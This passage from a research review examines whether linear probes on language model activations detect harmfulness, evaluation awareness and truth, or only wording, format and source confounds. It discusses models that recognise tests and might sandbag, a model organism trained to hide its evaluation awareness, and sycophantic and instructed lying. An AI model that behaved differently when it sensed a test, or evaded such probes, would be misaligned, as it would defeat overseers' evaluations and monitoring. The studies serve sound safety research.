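The margin also depends on which text features the baseline uses and how many labels it is trained on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares a safety probe with classifiers based on single words, on words plus word pairs, on sequences of three to five characters, and on length alone. The character sequences were the strongest baseline, so comparing the probe only with single words would have made it look stronger. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

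### Changing the meaning and keeping the wording

Researchers have to change the harm and the wording of requests separately to find out which one a probe uses. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful requests and either Alpaca or Dolly, then tested the probes on the rewrites. Across three models and four collections of harmful requests, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites as harmful.

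In the next step, GPT-4o paraphrased the innocent rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. The probes now flagged between 0% and 17%. For Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench, the shares of prompts flagged were:

| | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | about 99% | not tested |
| Harmless request | 79% | 4% |

Removing the harm but keeping the wording lowered the share by about 20 points, compared with 75 points for changing the wording but keeping the meaning. This is much stronger evidence than the word counts because it measures the probe's own responses. The probe responds mainly to phrasing, but also somewhat to content.

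The experiment has two weaknesses. The rewriting prompt asked GPT-4o for replacements that resembled the original words in sound or form, and some results are odd English, like "a bread". The probe has to classify even odd text as harmful or harmless, and might classify more natural harmless requests differently. The more serious weakness is the empty cell in the table, where paraphrases of the harmful originals would go. The probe may classify the existing paraphrases as harmless simply because GPT-4o wrote them, since a language model also wrote the Alpaca prompts used as the harmless class. Testing paraphrases of the harmful originals would have shown whether the probe's response to content depends on the phrasing around it.

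Individual words seem to matter too. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these. The probes in the transfer test flagged only 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, so unfamiliar material alone probably doesn't explain the false alarms. A set of equally short questions without the alarming words would be a better comparison than Dolly.

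When Wang and colleagues instead asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. The models weren't given labels from these collections, so they can't have learned the same accidental differences as the probes. They could still have reacted to alarming words, and the innocent rewrites would have been a harder test.

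### Training on mixed sources

Training on many collections can keep any single style from going with the label, but the probe can still do worse on a collection it wasn't trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections with 105,000 prompts in total, covering harmful requests, several kinds of attack on a model's instructions, and ordinary use. In standard cross-validation, where every collection contributes to both training and test data, a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each collection in turn and trained on the other 17, the AUROC on the held-out collections fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

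Mixed training therefore helps but does not fix the failure. When HarmBench was the collection left out, the Llama probe classified 43% of it correctly, or 65% when it used the activation at a different token. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model classified 29% and 7.5% correctly. Accuracy again understates how well a probe ranks prompts. David and Fomin (2026) used a similar probe and 13 collections in *Prompted to Discriminate*, and found an AUROC of about 0.81 for the left-out HarmBench prompts against a common pool of harmless ones.

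Accuracy may fall partly because six of Fomin's collections are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of these collections also predicts the label. Such features are easy to find. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features of the activations identified a prompt's source collection 96.6% of the time. But accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on a group of collections that contain both classes. Balancing the classes, reweighting the examples, deleting directions that identify the collection, and training the classifier to ignore the source did not eliminate the loss.

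Fomin also checked which features of the probe depended on particular collections. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without collection $i$, the retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 without one collection, its retention is 0.1. A negative retention means the weight changed sign. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts tied to particular collections. These shortcuts may not cause the failure, however, since David and Fomin report that the earlier experiments found they did not account for the gap.

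A better mix would include exceptions to the accidental pattern. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax data breach happened. A simple linear probe wrongly flagged 11% of new hard negatives, and the paper's selected design flagged 7%. These rates are far below the 40% to 80% on XSTest, although the prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

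Their results also show the limits of changing only the data. Adding long prompts to one probe's training set cut the share of long-prompt attacks it missed from 88% to 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The design they selected, which scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, missed 3% without training on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both diverse data and a suitable design. No probe in their study was best on every kind of test data.

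Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, went further and built data in which wording barely correlates with the label. They note that in many public safety collections the label can be predicted from the words alone, and that on some of these a probe nearly reaches its best performance with only 32 labels. They wrote minimal pairs, which are two examples that share nearly all their words but have opposite labels. One pair consists of a request about which printer makes passable banknotes and the same request about stage money. If a word kept appearing under one label, they used it under the other in later pairs. In the earlier algebra, a feature shared by both members of every pair has $p = q$, so it drops out of the difference of means.

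Probes need far more labels for such data. On pairs of true and false statements, they stayed near chance with a few dozen labels. With a million, the AUROC of a probe that combined all layers and tokens was 0.82 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.944 for one with 72 billion. To get halfway from chance to its best result, the probe needed about 8,200 labels on the small model and 240 on the large one. Results for harmful requests followed the same general pattern. Activations therefore seem to contain information beyond the choice of single words, but a probe may not find it when an easier cue is available. Even with such data, a million labels might be enough for a probe to learn longer phrases that tend to occur in one class.

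David and Fomin also improved their probe by adding a short instruction after each prompt that told the model to classify it, and taking the activation at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91, and the average gain over nine collections was 3.8 points. Telling the model to sort prompts into classes called only "A" and "B" worked about equally well, so the gain is hard to attribute to the concept of harm. They explicitly make no claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

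### Random labels

A flexible enough probe could also succeed by memorising its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

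A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real task might come from memorising. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

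Two papers object to this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but always has the same label in the control, so the control rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe at all. In its experiments, control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy must also depend on the activations.

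For harmful requests, a more basic limit is that random labels control for memorising but not for differences in style between collections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. But if each prompt gets its own random label, a probe that detects a collection's style will also have high selectivity, because style predicts the real labels and not the random ones.

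A control that preserves a confound can show whether a probe uses more than that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed states in a model's step-by-step reasoning, where some positions in the text have a higher success rate than others. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position. An equivalent control for harmful requests would shuffle labels within each collection, but that changes nothing in a collection with only one class.

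### Untrained networks and raw input

Another baseline keeps the real labels but uses an untrained model. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) compares probes for text genre on Mistral-7B with probes on a copy of the model whose parameters are all random. It argues that if the trained model gives better results, the probes rely on true representations and not on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because training also improves how a model encodes topic and format, so a probe that relies on those confounds would also do better on the trained model.

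A linear probe can sometimes recover information from raw input, without a network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) used linear probes to predict the positions of objects in 20,000 simple generated scenes with four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in the style of a Western. It measured the results by $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that the probe predicts. $R^2$ was 0.91 on activations from DINOv3, a trained image model, and 0.995 on the raw pixels of the images, shrunk to 32 by 32.

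The result is less surprising because each object moves within its own fixed part of the picture. High accuracy can also be easy to reach for a more general reason. Kutluozen and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that a linear probe can recover smooth properties of the input to any desired accuracy from enough random features. In a simulation with two properties, a probe on an untrained network with about 100 units reached an $R^2$ close to 1.

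An untrained baseline's score depends on the probe's settings. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, an untrained DINOv3 reached an $R^2$ of only 0.33. Its activations vary much less than the trained model's, so its probe needs larger weights and the same penalty lowers its score more. When the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network, the untrained one reached 0.66.

Transfer between the two styles separated trained from untrained networks more clearly, though not in every case. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style, applied them to the other, and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions. For the trained DINOv3, the correlation was 0.381 in one direction and 0.533 in the other, compared with 0.074 and 0.099 for untrained versions. The table averages both directions.

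| Image model | $R^2$ within a style, trained | Untrained | Correlation across styles, trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

An untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the trained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained version. Successful transfer shows that a direction is not tied to one style, but it doesn't prove that training produced the direction.

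### Predicting activations from the concept

Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting reverse predictivity, among other measures, beside a probe's accuracy. It is the share of the variance in the activations $h$ that a linear function $\hat h(z)$ of the known properties $z$ can predict:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

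Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals the property exactly, and 99 others have the same variance but are unrelated to it. A probe recovers the property perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 0.01. In the scenes with people and animals, reverse predictivity was 0.188 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.023 for the untrained one. The ratio between these values is much larger than the ratio between the two models' $R^2$ values in the ordinary direction.

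A network can also score high without having learned anything. On dSprites, a set of images of plain shapes, an untrained DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the trained one scored 0.09. Position and size account for much of the variation in these images, so a network that hardly changes its input scores well. A low value for harmfulness would not show that a probe was confounded, because a language model has to encode much besides harm.

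*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoding probe, which also predicts activations, but from several groups of interpretable features, such as grammar, vocabulary and speaker identity. This makes the groups' contributions comparable and addresses the distortion that correlated features can cause in an ordinary probe. In the text and speech models studied, grammar and vocabulary each contributed independently. For harmful requests, one could predict activations from both the harm label and the source collection, and measure how much the harm label adds, though this too would require collections that contain both harmful and harmless requests.

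## Evaluation-awareness probes and the format of the prompt

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its results are a poor guide to how it will behave in ordinary use. For example, it might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous abilities. Asking the model whether it is being tested makes the conversation look more like a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, therefore looked in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B for signs that the model can tell the two apart.

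Researchers who build an evaluation-awareness probe need examples of prompts the model takes for tests and prompts it takes for ordinary use, but they don't know which prompts are which. A convenient substitute is to label prompts by origin, with those from published benchmarks as tests and logged user chats as ordinary use. But benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions and short maths problems, and chats mostly don't, so a prompt's format is correlated with its label.

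Nguyen and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions from six training sets. One contrasted a collection of reasoning questions with user chats. Their preferred direction came from a cleaner contrast, which paired a question about whether the model knew it was being evaluated with the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. But they scored all the directions on 400 prompts that mixed multiple-choice questions with real user requests. The preferred direction had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that it had captured meaningful features and not spurious correlations, but those baselines were too weak to support this. A word-count classifier that Noël trained on the same prompts reached 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that the probe tended to mistake users' maths questions for tests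 when they resembled benchmark problems.

Choosing the best layer raises scores further. Noël examined a later study that reports the largest distance from chance over all layers, $\max_\ell |\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5|$. This number is above zero even for a meaningless direction. Noël measured how far above by rebuilding the study's directions with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

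### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to separate format from context. Each format appears in both contexts:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | First turns from MuTual, a dialogue dataset | First turns of user chats from ShareGPT |

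The usual probe is trained only on the original benchmark questions and the original chats. Those two groups also differed in length, with a median of 248 characters for the questions and 113 for the chats. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chats from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrote the chats. It first identified those that suited the style of one of the three benchmarks, and Devbunova dropped the others. The model then turned the remaining chats into questions with four options or structured word problems. Its instructions were to keep the user's task, leave the correct option unmarked and avoid any mention of evaluation. Some rewrites still contained an answer. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten chats as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to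 95% afterwards.

The probes used logistic regression on the last-token activation of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of each group that they classified as tests at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions (test) | Dialogue turns (test) | Chats (ordinary use) | Rewritten chats (ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
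| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe (first row) classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests, and the figure hardly changed at other layers. Machine authorship can't explain this, because DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the chats in a formal academic tone without benchmark structure, and the probe classified almost none of those as tests. This is strong evidence that the standard probe responds to the layout of a benchmark question.

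### Format or source

Training on all four groups, as in the second row, seems to fix the problem. Format no longer predicts the label, and errors on the rewritten chats fall to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe has learned the underlying concept.

But the source of a prompt still predicts the label perfectly. Every free-form test prompt comes from MuTual, and every ordinary prompt in benchmark format is a DeepSeek rewrite. The test set was a random fifth of the same pooled data, so a probe that had only learned to tell the four sources apart would also do well on it.

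A linear probe can do this without any feature that benchmark questions and MuTual dialogues share. The average activations of the four sources are points in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where four points will almost never lie in one plane. They therefore form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any two corners from the other two. A simple control would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and chats in one class and dialogue turns and rewritten chats in the other. If that probe were about as accurate, the 7.2% would be no evidence for a concept of evaluation. This control adapts Hewitt and Liang's random labels to whole sources.

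Two of Devbunova's results suggest that the probe does rely on a prompt's source. The probe classified 100% of the first turns of MuTual dialogues as tests, even though a first turn leaves out the rest of the conversation and the question about it, so little in it indicates a test. It also classified none of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, though these are also free-form benchmark prompts. Devbunova infers that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. If every prompt from a benchmark counts as a test, the probe also got all the free-form test prompts from the one new source wrong. Llama may not represent harmful requests as tests, but then it is hard to explain why it would represent a line of everyday dialogue as one.

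To settle the question, researchers would have to apply the probe, without retraining, to new sources for the two difficult groups. Multiple-choice and maths questions from real chatbot users, which appear in logs like those Nguyen and colleagues used, could replace the rewritten chats. Open questions from a benchmark such as TruthfulQA could replace the dialogue turns. Adding benchmark questions that DeepSeek had rewritten as casual requests would also help, because machine rewriting would then occur in both classes. A probe for context should classify most of the open benchmark questions as tests but few of the users' questions. A probe for format should do the opposite, and there is no reason to expect a probe for the four original sources to get either group right.

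A student who pastes an exam question into a chat may produce exactly the same text as a benchmark prompt. The model's activations are then identical too, so no probe can classify both prompts correctly. The new prompts therefore need some clue to their purpose besides their format.

### What the model takes for a test

Labeling the rewritten chats by their origin may also be wrong. A request rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, and a model that is good at detecting tests could reasonably classify it as one.

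Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models to classify Devbunova's prompts. The assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the rewritten chats. The standard probe therefore made the same mistake as the Llama model whose activations it used. The probe may well track whether the model takes a prompt for a test, which is closer to what evaluation awareness means than where the prompt came from, which the probe doesn't track.

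Nayan and colleagues make the most extensive case that evaluation awareness is real but consists of several separate capabilities. On 500 ordinary transcripts, 24 of the 37 open models they studied distinguished tests from real use better than chance, and the best model had an AUROC of 0.714. On the crossed data, the best AUROC was only 0.622. They then compared six measures across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. Models that were better at detecting tests in transcripts changed their answers to harmful requests less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79). Transcript detection did not correlate significantly with detection on the crossed data (ρ = −0.18) or with probe scores (ρ = −0.11).

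This pattern fits separate capabilities, but it would also arise if some of the measures were noisy or mostly reflected format. With only 32 to 36 models in each comparison, moderate correlations are easy to miss.

Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic probe on Gemma-2-9B to show that the model represents more than the prompt's format. They used the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used for scoring, then rewrote held-out prompts in three ways. The model's accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the rewriting makes the model's answers less accurate but leaves its internal distinction intact.

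However, these rewrites add the same text to every prompt. One adds an instruction to answer in a fixed format, and the other two begin by stating that the assistant is undergoing testing. If the added text shifts every activation by the same vector, every score changes by the same amount and the AUROC stays the same. The original differences in wording and format remain, and they were enough for an AUROC of 0.993 without any activations. The fall in accuracy is also unsurprising, since a model that has just been told it is being tested will probably classify more prompts as tests. Nayan and colleagues also tried neutral paraphrases, which change the original wording and significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. Probe scores on these paraphrases would be better evidence, but their results for this probe cover only the prompts with added text.

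Another of their experiments gives modest evidence that the directions detect something beyond format. They built directions in ten Gemma models using Nguyen and colleagues' method and applied them to the crossed data. These directions were not trained on Devbunova's four sources, so they couldn't have learned to tell those sources apart. AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. But the researchers chose that layer by its score on the same data, and the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60.

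Steering gives more support. Adding a direction of this kind at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the AUROC on the transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random vector changed it by only 0.009. The same intervention changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The direction therefore affects behaviour, although a direction for test-like format might too.

### Matched prompt pairs

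Matched prompt pairs are meant to keep differences in format out of the construction data. The two prompts in a pair have nearly the same form, but one describes a test and the other describes real use. Hua and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs for an earlier steering study. One pair contrasts "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used these pairs to compute a difference-of-means direction in each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It tested the directions on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. In every model, AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

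Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two test collections differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched pairs make it unlikely that such differences dominate the direction. The pairs do make this less likely, but they control for these differences only in the data used to build the direction. A direction with a small component for formality or length could still separate MASK from WildChat if the collections differ greatly in formality or length. One result suggests that this happens. When the researchers averaged the scores over all tokens in Nemotron, the largest model, the direction separated the collections with an AUROC of about 0.3, which is below chance. The threshold they had set with GSM8K and TruthfulQA had the wrong orientation for MASK, which should not happen if the direction measures evaluation.

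The prompts in a pair will also always differ in something besides the concept. The word "real" appears in eight of the 16 prompts about real use and in none of the prompts about tests, so the direction probably includes a component for that word.

In Noël's crossed framings, only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all wordings, while 39.9% depended on how the prompt described a test and 31.5% on how it described normal use. Averaging over 16 independent pairs would divide the last two shares by 16, reducing their total to about 4.5 points. The 27.3 points common to all pairs would then make up about 86% of the remaining variance. This assumes that the pairs by Hua and colleagues vary about as much as Noël's. Sixteen pairs are much better than one, but averaging can't remove an unwanted feature that most of the pairs share.

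When a study uses only one pair of wordings, its conclusion can depend on which pair it uses. Noël computed the correlation between probe score and model size in four Qwen models. The correlation was +0.94 with one description of normal use and −0.82 with another, while the description of a test stayed the same. More test questions would hardly have made the comparison more reliable, because the wording changed the ranking of the models. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine wordings, under a generous assumption about how much the models really differ.

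### Labels from the model's own output

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) labeled prompts by the model's response instead of by the prompts' origin. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to leave out any reasoning about tests or the sign. This let them label each prompt by whether the model added §, even when it never mentioned a test.

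Whether the model adds the sign depends on what the system prompt says about evaluation. The model added it to 5.0% of its answers on HarmBench, but to 94.3% when the system prompt said that it was being evaluated. When the system prompt said that it was not, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested. Without such a statement, the sign mostly depends on the format of the question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but in 14.8% on WildChat. It was also more common on prompts where the original model had written that the question looked like a test. Probes therefore have an easy task, because the model uses conspicuous cues.

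Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes on the original model and used them to predict the sign in the trained one. Four were directions from contrasting prompts. One of these four used all 16 pairs by Hua and colleagues, which Heidari and colleagues also used. The best of the ten probes came from sentences in which the original model reasoned about being tested. The table shows the AUROC of the 16-pair probe and the best probe just before the model starts to reason.

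| Test set | Sixteen matched pairs | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The medians for the four contrastive directions ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and all four were below chance on WildChat. The score of 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, may be explained by the first word of each prompt, which is either "Answer" or "Make" and alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the model's reasoning, immediately after the position in the table, the matched-pair direction's score dropped to 0.427. Even the best probe's median of 0.661 is unimpressive, because it is below the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions, which was 0.692.

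The same 16 pairs gave AUROCs above 0.7 in one study and a median of 0.485 in the other, probably mainly because the studies made different comparisons. Heidari and colleagues separated two collections, so any feature that differed between them could help. Donnelly and colleagues separated prompts within a collection, where source is constant and format varies much less. The studies also used different models, and Donnelly and colleagues chose each layer on separate data instead of taking the best test score. Their extra training could also have changed how the model represents evaluation, so that directions from the original model would miss it. Applying the directions within collections in a model without that training would help separate these explanations, but it would need another source of labels.

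Heidari and colleagues came close to such a test with 1,000 MASK prompts. Another language model rated how clearly each model's text showed awareness of being evaluated, and they compared these ratings with the prompts' probe scores. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in absolute value at any layer, and in four of the six models its peak was below that of random directions. But at least 93.9% of each model's texts got the lowest rating, so there was little variation to predict.

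In both studies, steering with the matched-pair direction changed what the model wrote, even though the direction predicted little. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards evaluation, the rating rose by up to about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. When Donnelly and colleagues steered towards evaluation on WildChat, the rate of the sign rose from 14.8% to 37.5%. Steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.9%.

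## Truth directions learned from one kind of statement

Researchers can usually establish whether a statement is true much more easily than whether a prompt counts as a test. This makes truth convenient for transfer tests, because a researcher can build a direction from statements about cities, apply it to statements about chemistry, and trust the labels in both. The results range from almost perfect to worse than chance, sometimes for the same probe.

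### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's detector, a small neural network that classifies statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They trained it on six sets of statements, on topics such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested it on a set of scientific statements. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the scientific statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. This was worse than chance, since about half of the negated statements were true. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

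Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the detector had probably found some feature that correlates with truth only in statements like those it was trained on. Marks and Tegmark suggest one candidate, which they call close association. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. The correlation between truth and the probability a model assigns to a text also reverses with negation. Using log probabilities from LLaMA-2-70B, it was 0.85 for their statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated versions.

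Replacing "larger than" with "smaller than" can also reverse such a feature's relation to truth. If a model encodes whether the first number in a comparison is bigger, that feature is present in true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison in LLaMA-2-13B, but along a common direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

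### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the reversal with two directions. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The activation of a statement is approximately

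$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for its topic and polarity, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

Suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0), $t_P$ is (0, 1.5) and $\mu$ is zero. True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 1.5) and false ones at (−1, −1.5), so their difference of means is (2, 3). True negations lie at (1, −1.5) and score 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 on this direction, while false negations lie at (−1, 1.5) and score +2.5. The direction ranks every false negation above every true one. If the construction data contain both kinds in equal numbers, the second coordinate cancels and the difference of means is (2, 0). With random noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, the AUROCs are:

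| Construction data | Direction | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | (2, 3) | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Affirmative and negated | (2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The general direction is worse on affirmative statements because it leaves out a feature that is useful there. The class difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Their dot product is $4(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2)$, so a direction fitted to affirmative statements reverses true and false on negated statements whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$.

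Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from statements on six topics, in affirmative and negated form, and tested them on a topic they had left out. In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction had AUROCs close to 1 for both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts. On topics left out of training, ordinary probes trained on both forms had an average accuracy of 94.6% for logistic regression and 92.2% for the difference of means.

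These results come from layer 12 alone. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it generalised well only from the middle layers onwards. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more.

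The equation explains this sequence, because the sign of the transfer depends on which direction is longer. The two-dimensional picture therefore describes only one stage of the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and their negations start out opposite, become perpendicular and finally align.

### What the wording explains

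Truth probes compare better with text-only classifiers than the harmful-request probes do. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the characters and words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without activations. These classifiers scored near chance within most of the datasets. A classifier trained on number comparisons was right 49% of the time on statements about Spanish translations, compared with 97% for the published probes. One trained on statements about cities and their negations was right 50% of the time on negated statements about translations, compared with 96% to 99% for the probes.

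The number comparisons are an exception. Their wording alone predicted truth with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99 within a dataset, probably because the same few dozen numbers recur. For example, a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. Success within those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a truth direction. However, the probe also transfers from them to Spanish vocabulary, which is strong evidence that it detects more than wording.

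### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across a wider range. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, about the world
- logical, about what follows from what
- fictional, about events in invented worlds
- ethical, judgements that an action is or is not wrong.

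The first four types have about 1,200 examples each. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the true claims and then turned them into false ones. The ethical examples come from an existing dataset.

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a science or mathematics question and recorded its answer. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They labelled the response a lie if the user favoured a different answer from the model's original one and the model switched to it. The honest counterpart has the same question and biography, but the user favours the model's original answer and the model repeats it.

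For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues put ordinary true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user then expects falsehoods, they labelled the true statements as lies. They also added three existing tests of deception, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play, which brought the number of domains to ten.

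The main probes used logistic regression on activations averaged over the model's response. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the domain it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four and on some of the existing deception tests, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new sets of lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best single-domain probe.

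Because the labels in that set are reversed, an AUROC of 0.28 means that the probe detects truth with an AUROC of about 0.72. The 0.55 is harder to explain. If the instruction to be dishonest left the model's encoding of truth unchanged, an ordinary truth probe would have an AUROC near 0 on these labels, but it barely separates the classes. The instruction therefore seems to change how the model encodes the statements, or at least how strongly they differ along the ordinary truth direction.

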